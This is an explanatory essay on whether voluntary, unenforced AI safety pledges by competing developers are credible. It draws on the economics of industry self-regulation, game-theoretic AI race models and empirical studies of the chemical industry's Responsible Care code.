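# Free-riding and credibility in voluntary AI safety commitments by several firms

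## Why rival firms sign joint safety pledges and how a signer can free-ride

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise that a company can decline to make and that sets no penalty for breaking it. AI companies have made several such pledges together, including a list of safety commitments that one group agreed with the White House in 2023 and further promises that a second group made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signers (firms that have publicly joined a pledge, whether or not they keep it) compete with one another, and several are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and car manufacturers adopted joint codes long before AI companies did, and economists and management scholars have spent about three decades studying when such codes change what firms do.

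It is odd that rival firms sign joint safety pledges, because safety work costs money and a firm that skips it can sell for less. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that a firm which takes on costs the law does not require, and gets nothing back, will eventually lose its market to cheaper competitors. He accepts that a few managers may be altruistic but expects shareholders to remove most of them. So a firm that signs a pledge and intends to keep it must be getting something in return.

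### What a firm gains by signing with its rivals

One reason to sign a joint pledge is protection from other firms' mistakes. In the economist Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation, outsiders who can't see individual conduct clearly judge each member by the group's record, and newcomers inherit the bad name their predecessors earned. Tirole had in mind the people inside a single firm. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, apply the idea to whole industries, whose firms share a "reputation commons" that any one of them can spoil for the rest, as one user can spoil a shared fishing ground.

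Stock prices offer some evidence that one firm's failure harms its rivals. One of the older studies that Barnett and King collect found that a drug recall by a single manufacturer lowered the shares of 50 rival firms by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company issuing the recall. Investors also marked down American electric utilities as a group after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. These figures don't isolate why the harm spreads. Shareholders may have expected the public to think worse of every firm, or the government to impose a new rule on all of them. Governments do penalize whole industries. When the U.S. government couldn't tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup.

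*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the argument to frontier AI. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. He counts this among the collective action problems that leave developers taking too little care. Each firm would like the others to be careful but has to pay the full cost of its own precautions.

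A careful firm could try to distinguish itself from its competitors by publishing its own safety record, but Lenox thinks this usually fails. Outsiders have no comparable records from those competitors, and activists may target the firm because it is the one they can examine. If customers and officials could rank firms reliably, good firms could advertise their own safety and would have little need for a joint code.

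Another motive is to keep the government away. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the standard model of this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their game, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising for a law. If they organise, lobbying by both sides settles how strict the law will be. The firms' best move is often to cut just enough pollution that consumers would gain too little from a law to justify organising. Both sides can be better off, since they avoid the cost of organising and lobbying. In American data on toxic releases, the three economists also found that firms cut more where membership of conservation groups, their proxy for the threat of a law, was higher.

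That model has two implications for AI pledges. First, voluntary effort should rise and fall with the threat of legislation, so a pledge made under an interventionist government may weaken under a less interventionist one. Second, firms direct that effort at satisfying the people who would otherwise campaign for a law, which is a different goal from making the product safe, particularly when those people can't judge safety for themselves.

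Firms also sign to satisfy customers, staff and courts. Boycotts and lawsuits are expensive, and Lenox adds that a company with a bad reputation finds it harder to hire and keep good people. A firm sued for negligence can cite its membership of a recognised code as evidence that it followed accepted practice, whatever its actual record. This gives firms that expect legal trouble a reason to sign.

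Most of these gains come from the industry's reputation. This explains why Nash, in a survey of American trade associations' environmental codes, found them in industries that the public and the government regarded as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. She also observed that a firm can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining it.

### Staying out, and signing without complying

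Free-riding means benefiting from others' work without doing your share, and a safety pledge allows it in two ways. A firm can stay out and still benefit if the signers calm the public and so prevent a threatened law. Or it can sign and skip the expensive part, which is shirking. Lenox keeps the term "free riders" for firms that stay out and calls the shirkers "laggards". He also identifies "leaders", who join and do the work, and "loners", who do the work without joining, sometimes because they don't want to be associated with the laggards.

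A firm that stays out does limited damage, because everyone can see that its name is missing and the code may survive without it. The political economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a big enough member will sometimes pay for a collective good even while others free-ride, because it captures so much of the benefit itself. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, apply this to firms with large sales or famous brands, which lose most when the industry's reputation suffers. Olson also thought free-riding was easier to overcome in small groups, which is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies matter.

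Signers that shirk do more harm than firms that never sign, because the public identifies them with the signers that comply. King and Lenox attribute shirking to two processes, which they name with terms from the economics of insurance. The first is adverse selection, which affects who joins. If nobody can keep bad performers out, the firms with the most to hide have the strongest reason to sign, because they most need the pledge's good name. The second is moral hazard, which affects what members do after joining. Once a firm has the pledge's good name, it has less reason to make further effort if outsiders can't see what it does. Either process can occur without the other, so even firms that all signed sincerely may slacken.

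King and Lenox also point out that firms left alone would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something about each firm from the differences. A common code makes the firms look alike, an effect they call a "smoke screen". A joint pledge can therefore leave the public knowing less than it would have known without one.

### An illustration with numbers

In this invented example, a signer gains 10 from being believed and gives up 6 by keeping the pledge. Outsiders catch a shirker with probability 0.1, and a shirker that is caught loses 20. A firm that doesn't sign gets 0.

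| | Detection 0.1, pledge believed | Detection 0.5, pledge believed | Detection 0.1, pledge discounted to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Sign and shirk | 10 − (0.1 × 20) = 8 | 10 − (0.5 × 20) = 0 | 5 − (0.1 × 20) = 3 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a firm does better by signing and complying than by staying out, and better still by signing and shirking. If the chance of detection rises to 0.5, shirking earns nothing, so the firm complies. The firm switches at 0.3, where the expected loss from being caught (0.3 × 20) equals the cost of complying. The value of being believed doesn't affect this threshold, because a signer gets it whether it complies or shirks. Making a pledge more prestigious therefore attracts more signers but doesn't make them more likely to comply.

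With the detection rate back at 0.1, if outsiders learn that half the signers shirk, they discount the pledge and a signature is worth only 5. The honest signer loses 1 and leaves, while the shirker still gains 3 and stays. If outsiders also notice the departures, they will conclude that only shirkers remain. The signature then becomes worthless, and even a shirker expects to lose 2. King and Lenox compare this to the "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones end up driving the good ones off the market. Their remedy is outsiders who can tell honest signers from shirkers. But the pledge loses value only if outsiders notice the shirking. If no outsider can judge the firms at all, the payoffs stay as in the first column and shirkers keep gaining 8.

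The example favors signing by assuming that a firm that stays out gets 0. If the signers' good reputation also benefits non-signers and gives them 5, an honest signer, which gets 4, would do better to stay out, but a shirker, which gets 8, would still sign. The example also leaves out competition between the firms, in which one firm's caution may let another take the market. Formal models of AI competition address this.

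A signature is informative if it is a costly signal, an idea the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. Such a signal is an act that a careful firm can afford but a careless one cannot. Suppose that a careless firm would have to spend 12 to meet the pledge because it starts from further behind, and that the probability of detection is 0.6. The careless firm would end up at −2 whether it complied or shirked, so it doesn't sign. The careful firm still earns 4, and outsiders can now tell the two apart by who has signed. Barnett and King describe what this requires in practice. Membership must be too expensive for poor performers but still worthwhile for good ones. A credible party, usually a third-party auditor, must certify compliance, and outsiders need a way to reward or punish firms individually. A pledge that any company can sign with little effort does not meet the conditions on cost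 and proof.

### The case for informal pressure

Many sociologists and some legal scholars think this picture is too bleak. They hold that a code without formal penalties can still change conduct, and King and Lenox set out their reasons before testing them. The first is shame. A chief executive whose company comes last in a comparison will want to avoid coming last again, even if only other chief executives see the results. The second is that codes change what managers regard as normal. Once a firm has written a duty into its routines and hired people to carry it out, those people push for it from inside. The third is that codes bring specialists together to swap methods, and firms don't need to be forced to adopt a safer method if it is also cheaper.

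The arithmetic above gives a rough idea of how strong these forces must be. With detection at 0.1, shame would have to raise the loss from being caught above 60, or shared know-how would have to bring the cost of complying below 2. Either change looks large. But 0.1 was the public's chance of catching a shirker, and competitors know far more. They hire each other's staff and can often tell how credible a safety claim is. If peers catch a shirker four times in ten, and their contempt adds up to a loss of 20, the expected loss is 8, which exceeds the cost of complying. The argument for informal pressure is strongest among peers, but it depends on them both noticing the breach and caring about it.

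Its supporters can also cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that managed fisheries and forests for generations without a state to compel them, though they did punish rule-breakers. Lenox gives the example of New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off an overfisher's traps. Rival companies can't punish each other this freely, because antitrust law stops them from collectively boycotting a competitor or raising its prices, and destroying its property is a crime. Ostrom's cases are therefore better evidence that groups can govern themselves without a state than that they can do so without penalties.

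Still, Barnett and King find that firms kept up the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, for years although non-members also benefited, which pessimists need to explain. They also suspect that lax enforcement can be necessary to get firms to join, even though visible enforcement maintains outsiders' trust in the code. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King ranks direct sanctions first among the things that make a code work, followed by impartial checks on compliance. He thinks well-built voluntary codes can raise both profits and welfare.

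AI firms may copy each other's weakening of safety standards as well as each other's good practices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

### Five questions to ask of any code

Because the disagreement is about conditions, it is useful to compare codes that meet them with codes that don't. Five questions cover most of that comparison.

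- **Who may join?** If any firm can sign, adverse selection has a free hand. An entry test, or a record of expelling members, makes the list of names worth reading.
- **What exactly do signers promise?** A promise to test models before release leaves open which tests, for how long, and what result would stop the release. A firm can hardly break a promise that vague, and nobody can catch it shirking.
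- **Who can see whether a signer complies?** It may be the firm alone, its rivals, an external auditor (a body outside the firm that checks compliance) or the public. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that some technical checks on AI providers mean little without a trusted third party to vouch for them, which self-regulation by the providers alone does not supply.
- **What does a breach cost?** The loss may be embarrassment, expulsion, a cancelled contract or a fine. What matters is its size multiplied by the chance of detection, set against what the firm saves by shirking.
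- **What law stands behind the code?** A backstop is a regulator, court, insurer or law that acts if the voluntary arrangement fails. Some codes have none. Others become statutory codes, whose duties a public authority can enforce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the hard line that even a well-meaning AI company cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement, because shareholders may press it to cut corners later.

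## Game models of safety pledges between competing AI developers

Game theorists account for competition between signers by treating AI development as a race. Economists were modelling research races by about 1980, but, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, research in those models does not expose all the competitors to a common disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where developers choose once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. Later models let developers choose again during the race, and one of them includes a pledge.

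### A race with a finish line

The model with a pledge comes from a group led by the computer scientist The Anh Han. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) set out the race itself in *To regulate or not*. Two developers compete over W rounds for a large prize B, such as dominance of a new AI market. In each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The two also split a small benefit b every round in proportion to their speeds, which gives these payoffs per round:

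| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Play SAFE | −c + b/2 | −c + b/(s + 1) |
| Play UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With the group's usual values (c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5), the payoffs are 1 and 0.6 in the top row and 2.4 and 2 in the bottom row. These are much smaller than the prize, which is 10,000 over 100 rounds. A developer that always plays UNSAFE needs only W/s rounds to finish, and against a safe rival it takes the prize alone. But it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster rises with the share of rounds in which the developer skipped precautions, up to p for one that always skips them.

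On average per round, two developers that always play SAFE earn 51 each, nearly all of it from their half-shares of the prize. Two that always play UNSAFE reach the prize sooner and earn 77 × (1 − p) each, where 1 − p is their chance of avoiding disaster. When an UNSAFE developer faces a SAFE one, the UNSAFE developer earns 152.4 × (1 − p) and the SAFE developer earns 0.6.

Ignoring the small per-round sums, a safe pair does better than an unsafe pair when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 for s = 1.5. Safe play can still fail to spread above that threshold. Han's group uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try a strategy at random. UNSAFE spreads if it earns more than SAFE against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe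 developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer collects three times as much, s times as fast, so UNSAFE spreads when p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 for s = 1.5.

When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers come to play UNSAFE, although they would all earn more if they all played SAFE. At p = 0.6, two developers earn 51 each if both play SAFE and about 31 each if both play UNSAFE. But if only one plays UNSAFE, it earns 61 and the other earns 0.6, so each developer earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does.

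Tit-for-tat, the standard solution to such dilemmas, fails here because a developer that plays SAFE first and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the first round and never gets the prize.

In this model, "better" means a higher average payoff for the developers, and the loss from a disaster falls on the developer that took the risk. Han's group also tried sharing the loss among all the racers, which did not change either threshold in a short race. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. If outsiders bear much of the harm, society should prefer safe play even when p is well below 0.33.

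### Five ways to treat a pledge

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a stage before the race. Each developer may offer to play SAFE throughout, and the agreement holds only if both offer. They then follow the fortunes of five strategies:

- The shirker ("AU-in" in the paper) signs and plays UNSAFE.
- The punishing signer ("PS") signs, plays SAFE with a fellow signer, and punishes one that breaks the agreement.
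- The passive signer ("AS-in") signs and plays SAFE with a fellow signer, but leaves punishment to others.
- The open risk-taker ("AU-out") refuses to sign and plays UNSAFE.
- The safe non-signer ("AS-out") refuses to sign and plays SAFE anyway.

Both kinds of honest signer play UNSAFE against a rival that hasn't signed. This differs greatly from a promise to the public, which is supposed to hold whatever a competitor does.

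The passive signer free-rides on enforcement. Among honest signers, it earns exactly as much as a signer that punishes, so nothing stops passive signers from becoming common. Once they are common, shirkers do well. An unenforced signature changes no payoff in this model, so at p = 0.6 a shirker earns 61 against a passive signer and the passive signer earns 0.6, just as if nobody had signed.

Punishment slows the shirker and, in the peer version, also slows the signer that punishes it. Han and his co-authors compare two cases in which the shirker's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5. In the first, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7, so it stays ahead of the shirker. In the second, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0, so it stops while the shirker keeps moving. Unsurprisingly, some shirkers survive in the second case.

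The paper shows the strategies' exact shares only as curves on charts, but its text identifies which strategy prevails. Open risk-takers prevail at low p, punishing signers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signers in the upper part and beyond 0.78. The pledge reduces total unsafe play in the dilemma zone, and reduces it further when punishing takes little from the punisher's payoff.

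In the other version, an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations does the punishing. The punishing signer disappears from the list, since no developer has to give up anything to enforce the pledge, and the amount of unsafe play stays about the same. If the institution can cut a shirker's speed by 0.5 instead of 1, the pledge helps less in the dilemma zone.

Open risk-takers lose ground at p = 0.6 because signers refuse to play SAFE with them. Two signers earn 51 each, minus the cost of committing, while a signer and an open risk-taker both play UNSAFE and earn about 31. At p = 0.2, unsafe play earns 62 against 51 for the signers, so developers do better to stay out. Developers therefore sign when safe play earns more and stay out otherwise, without a regulator having to tell them which case applies.

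### Sanctions on pledge-breakers or on all risk-takers

That self-sorting is the authors' main argument for punishing only those who break a pledge. The obvious alternative is to punish all unsafe play, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) had modelled in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. It reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone, but it also suppressed risk-taking at low p, where taking the risk left the developers better off. Han, Santos and colleagues put the approaches side by side in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*. For s = 1.5 the results of the series come to this:

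| Probability of disaster | Better for developers as a group | No sanctions | Sanctions on all unsafe play | Sanctions on pledge-breakers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE prevails | Too much SAFE play if punishing is cheap and effective | UNSAFE prevails among non-signers |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | UNSAFE prevails | UNSAFE persists over much of the range if punishing is expensive | Mostly SAFE |
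| Above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE prevails | SAFE prevails | SAFE prevails |

To punish unsafe play by any developer, but only where it does harm, a regulator would have to know p and s in advance. It usually can't, because the risks of a technology become clear only after wide adoption, when the technology is hard to control. A rule that punishes only pledge-breakers doesn't require knowing p and s. It also helps careful developers judge their rivals, since refusing to sign reveals a rival's intentions.

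I would put less weight on this than the authors do.

The argument depends on the developers bearing the harm from a disaster themselves. If most of the harm would fall on other people, a developer would refuse to sign the pledge at risk levels where everyone else would want it to sign, and a rule that exempts non-signers would let it continue as before. In the model, a developer also gains from signing only through its rival's good conduct, which leaves out the usual reason for shirking, the public credit that comes with signing.

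Joining this pledge is optional, but unlike in an ordinary voluntary pledge, a signer accepts a penalty for breaking its word. Han and colleagues say that this goes beyond soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that governments can't directly enforce, and suggest that legal contracts could provide the enforcement. Their results therefore support enforceable agreements that firms are free to decline, but not promises without penalties.

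### Two firms that can slow down

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University released their model in September 2026, the month in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. It has no finish line and no pledge. Two firms earn profits continuously and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, X, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved past the threshold:

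D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

The hazard λ(D) is the rate at which disaster arrives if it hasn't happened yet:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in risk when a firm crosses the threshold, and φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows, though it may flatten out. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays exposed to the danger until safety catches up.

A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then firm i earns exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) per unit of time, so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, with α larger than β. The value of the firm is

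Vᵢ = ∫ exp(−rt − Λₜ) × exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) dt, from t = 0 onwards,

where r is the discount rate and Λₜ is the hazard accumulated so far. The term exp(−Λₜ) is the chance that no disaster has happened by time t.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and on the safety threshold. They can race forever, or they can "pace", moving at speed g so that they never cross the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the real, changing hazard.

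One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Per unit of initial profit, pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 1/2.5 = 0.4. Racing together is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard). With an effective hazard of 0.9, that is 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. The two values are equal when the effective hazard is (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5. This is the extra profit growth from racing together, and pacing together is better only if the effective hazard exceeds it.

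The same figure is the lower of the paper's two equilibrium cutoffs. A firm that races can never fall behind, so it gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. If that value exceeds the value of pacing, no agreement to pace will last.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, answers a different question: does a firm gain by slowing down while its rival keeps racing? A firm that slows alone gives up growth in its own profits at rate α and gets no relief from its rival's progress. A higher hazard is needed to justify that, here 1 instead of 0.5. With the other values unchanged, the regions look like this:

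| Effective hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither firm can gain by abandoning, where each firm's choice depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. The "pacing" strategy also specifies what a firm does from every starting point. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it, but the leader keeps racing if safety is too far behind.

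In the middle region both firms would rather pace, yet they can get stuck racing. The paper gives the example of a leader at the threshold whose rival is slightly behind and determined to race. The leader gets 0.3396 if it paces until the rival draws level and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it does slightly better by not pacing at all.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to D, firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities.

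The middle region is also where a pledge without penalties could help. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such a pledge, but pacing is in each firm's interest there if it expects the other to pace, and a public promise might create that expectation. Below the lower cutoff, a firm would break the promise, and above the upper cutoff, it already has reason to pace even if its rival won't.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a shorter version of Han's race, with a prize of 100 and about nine rounds on average. It calculates that if players either always play SAFE or always play UNSAFE, universal SAFE play sustains itself once the probability of disaster reaches about 0.515, while universal UNSAFE play sustains itself up to about 0.921. Between those figures either can last, and the outcome depends heavily on what the players expect of each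 other. Below 0.515, only a penalty or some other change in the payoffs would keep them playing SAFE. Disagreement about whether AI pledges need penalties is therefore partly about how dangerous the developers themselves think the race is.

### Progress that rivals can't see

In the game so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Real developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model brings neither profit nor risk, and the rival can't see it.

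Now a firm can agree to pace and race in secret for a period L. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close. The effect depends on the hazard:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at any lag.
- If it is at least that high, and the hazard itself always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag.
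- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any lag.

Joint racing remains a possible outcome in every case, including the last, because the paper uses a looser notion of equilibrium for this part.

With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61, where one unit of time is what a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a lag of 1, a firm that raced in secret would get about 0.41, compared with 0.40 for keeping its pledge. These lags can't be converted into months because the parameters are illustrative.

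To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator in the company, such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, to report on internal progress before release. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models and permission to tell competitors or the public what it finds. It would not need the power to punish, because the rival's response is the deterrent.

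### How far the assumptions hold

More than two firms develop frontier AI. In the baseline race of Han and colleagues, adding teams enlarges the dilemma zone and eliminates the zone in which high risk alone leads developers to choose safety, since a bigger group is more likely to contain someone who plays UNSAFE and wins. The pledge model covers only two-party agreements and leaves larger ones to future work. Fudenberg and Koh's proofs also cover only two firms. In their model, the hazard depends on the firm furthest ahead, so a third firm that raced past the threshold would expose the other two to disaster however carefully they paced themselves.

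Recent work only partly addresses safety pledges among several firms. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the nine-round race to more than two companies, with language models as the players, but the companies choose only between safe and unsafe development and sign no pledges. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, claims that its central result would hold with more players but leaves the formal treatment to later work.

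The sanction is less plausible, because few companies can cut a competitor's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Han and colleagues had in mind reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate. A developer with its own chips, staff and money could carry on without collaborators, and antitrust law limits joint boycotts. Bad publicity might reduce its sales, but the baseline model suggests that this matters little when the prize is close. In that model, an unsafe developer that is found out loses its benefit for the round, and extending the loss to every later round did not change the results of a short race. The sanction would therefore have to come from an institution with real power over development, which means a law or an enforceable contract.

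Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem by using the race itself as the punishment. In one version, both firms keep to an agreed pace of development until either departs from it, and then both race forever. The threat is credible under their conditions because racing is the best reply to a racing rival. But carrying it out would leave everyone else facing the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat also relies on clear evidence of cheating, since a firm that mistook a rival's lucky breakthrough for a violation could set off the race by accident.

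Both models assume that firms can observe more than real developers readily can. Han's punishing signer reacts to an unsafe round as soon as it is over, but a competitor can't readily see whether a developer skipped a safety test. Fudenberg and Koh allow for delay, and in another 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, they study how the speed of monitoring and each firm's beliefs about its opponent's rationality affect a race in which stopping is irreversible. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is, and neither can move it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes letting players choose how much to invest in safety research, but its main model also puts the rate of safety progress outside their control. Real developers have no agreed measure of the safety threshold. A firm that speeds up can say that its safety research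 has advanced, and its rivals would have to judge that claim before they could call the speed-up a breach.

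## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code without penalties

American chemical companies adopted a joint code called Responsible Care in October 1989, and it has become one of the most closely studied voluntary codes. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency has required larger factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. This requirement applies whether or not a factory's owner has signed the code, so researchers can compare signers with other firms.

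Responsible Care came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council. A handful of sulfuric acid producers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

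The association made the code a condition of membership. Signers accepted ten guiding principles and six sets of management practices, more than 100 practices in all, on subjects from pollution prevention to emergency planning with neighbors. The practices covered which functions a firm should set up and which specialists it should employ, but not what results it should reach. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no target for their size. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

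Each year, every firm assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. At first the association set no deadline, and according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only the consultant who compiled the results knew how each firm was doing. The association tightened its oversight slowly. In 1996 its board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began telling one of its committees which firms were behind. In 1998 it required each firm to adopt at least one performance goal and report progress publicly. In June 2000 it decided to rank the members from 1 to 191 on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them.

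Officially, the association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code. It said it had expelled none by 2000, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law left it few penalties other than expulsion.

### Who belonged

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

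Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that specialized in chemicals were more likely to be members, as Olson's theory would predict. But members also tended to operate in the more polluting branches of the industry and to have plants that emitted more than comparable plants in the same branch.

King and Lenox read the second pattern as adverse selection. That reading is doubtful for 1990, because most of those firms already belonged to the association when it adopted Responsible Care and had presumably joined for its lobbying and other services. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, since they knew that membership included the code. They too were dirtier than non-members, but the difference within branches of the industry was small and close to what chance could produce. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they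 reported their emissions more carefully.

The study found no sign that shirkers were driving out honest signers, as in a "market for lemons". The firms that left were, if anything, dirtier than non-members, and the overall character of the membership hardly changed. Lenox thinks that large, specialized producers such as Dow and DuPont stayed because they had much to lose if the code collapsed. The firms that stayed out tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and he doubts anyone was worried by their absence.

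### Whether members cut pollution faster

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully report progress whether or not they had improved faster than firms outside the code. To compare the two groups, King and Lenox measured each firm's yearly improvement relative to similar plants, in standard deviations. A negative number in this table means that members improved more slowly. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

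| Comparison | Effect of membership per year | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, main estimate | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Firms, fixed effects | −0.070 | −0.148 to 0.008 |
| Plants, main estimate | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants, fixed effects | −0.009 | −0.050 to 0.032 |

The main estimates compare members with non-members after controlling for size, visibility, specialization and existing emissions, but members may still have differed in ways the data missed. The fixed-effects estimates account for lasting differences by comparing each firm or plant with itself before and after it entered or left the code. Neither fixed-effects estimate is statistically significant.

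Members may still have improved more slowly. The fixed-effects estimates are imprecise because they depend on the few firms that changed status, since a firm that belonged throughout can't be used to measure the effect of joining. The estimate for firms is larger than the main one. The estimate for plants is close to zero, and its range includes a small benefit. King and Lenox consider the evidence that the code slowed its members' improvement to be weak, and are more confident that the code did not speed it up.

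King and Lenox also compared the years before and after 1990. The annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. They suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, it improved the industry by putting pressure on companies that had never signed. But the data begin only in 1987, and any other pressure on non-members after 1990 would produce the same pattern.

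In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied the same question over a longer period, covering 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They criticize the earlier study for relying on plants' own reports of annual changes in output, because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80. They used the number of employees instead, which is also an imperfect measure of output.

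Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's main concern was self-selection. If firms that find pollution hard to cut are the ones that join, members will compare badly with non-members even if the code helps them cut emissions. The researchers therefore looked for instruments, meaning facts that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect what the plant under study emits. One set came from the firm's other plants. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the code with the rest of the company. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise change emissions in Louisiana, unless Dow carries the new methods from one plant to the other.

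Other instruments included whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed and whether it had been in the code the previous year. Both strongly predict membership, but it is less clear that they have no other connection with pollution, because long-standing members may have similar ages, equipment or management.

An ordinary regression put members' pollution per employee about 20 percent higher than that of similar non-members. After the correction for self-selection, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was not statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in which firms joined rather than from the effect of membership. The 95 percent range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so even the most favorable estimate in that range is a very small improvement.

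Some versions of the analysis let the effect of membership differ between periods, and in these, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. Pollution per employee was falling by about 6 percent a year across all the plants, so such an increase would cancel more than a year's decline. No version showed a statistically significant average reduction.

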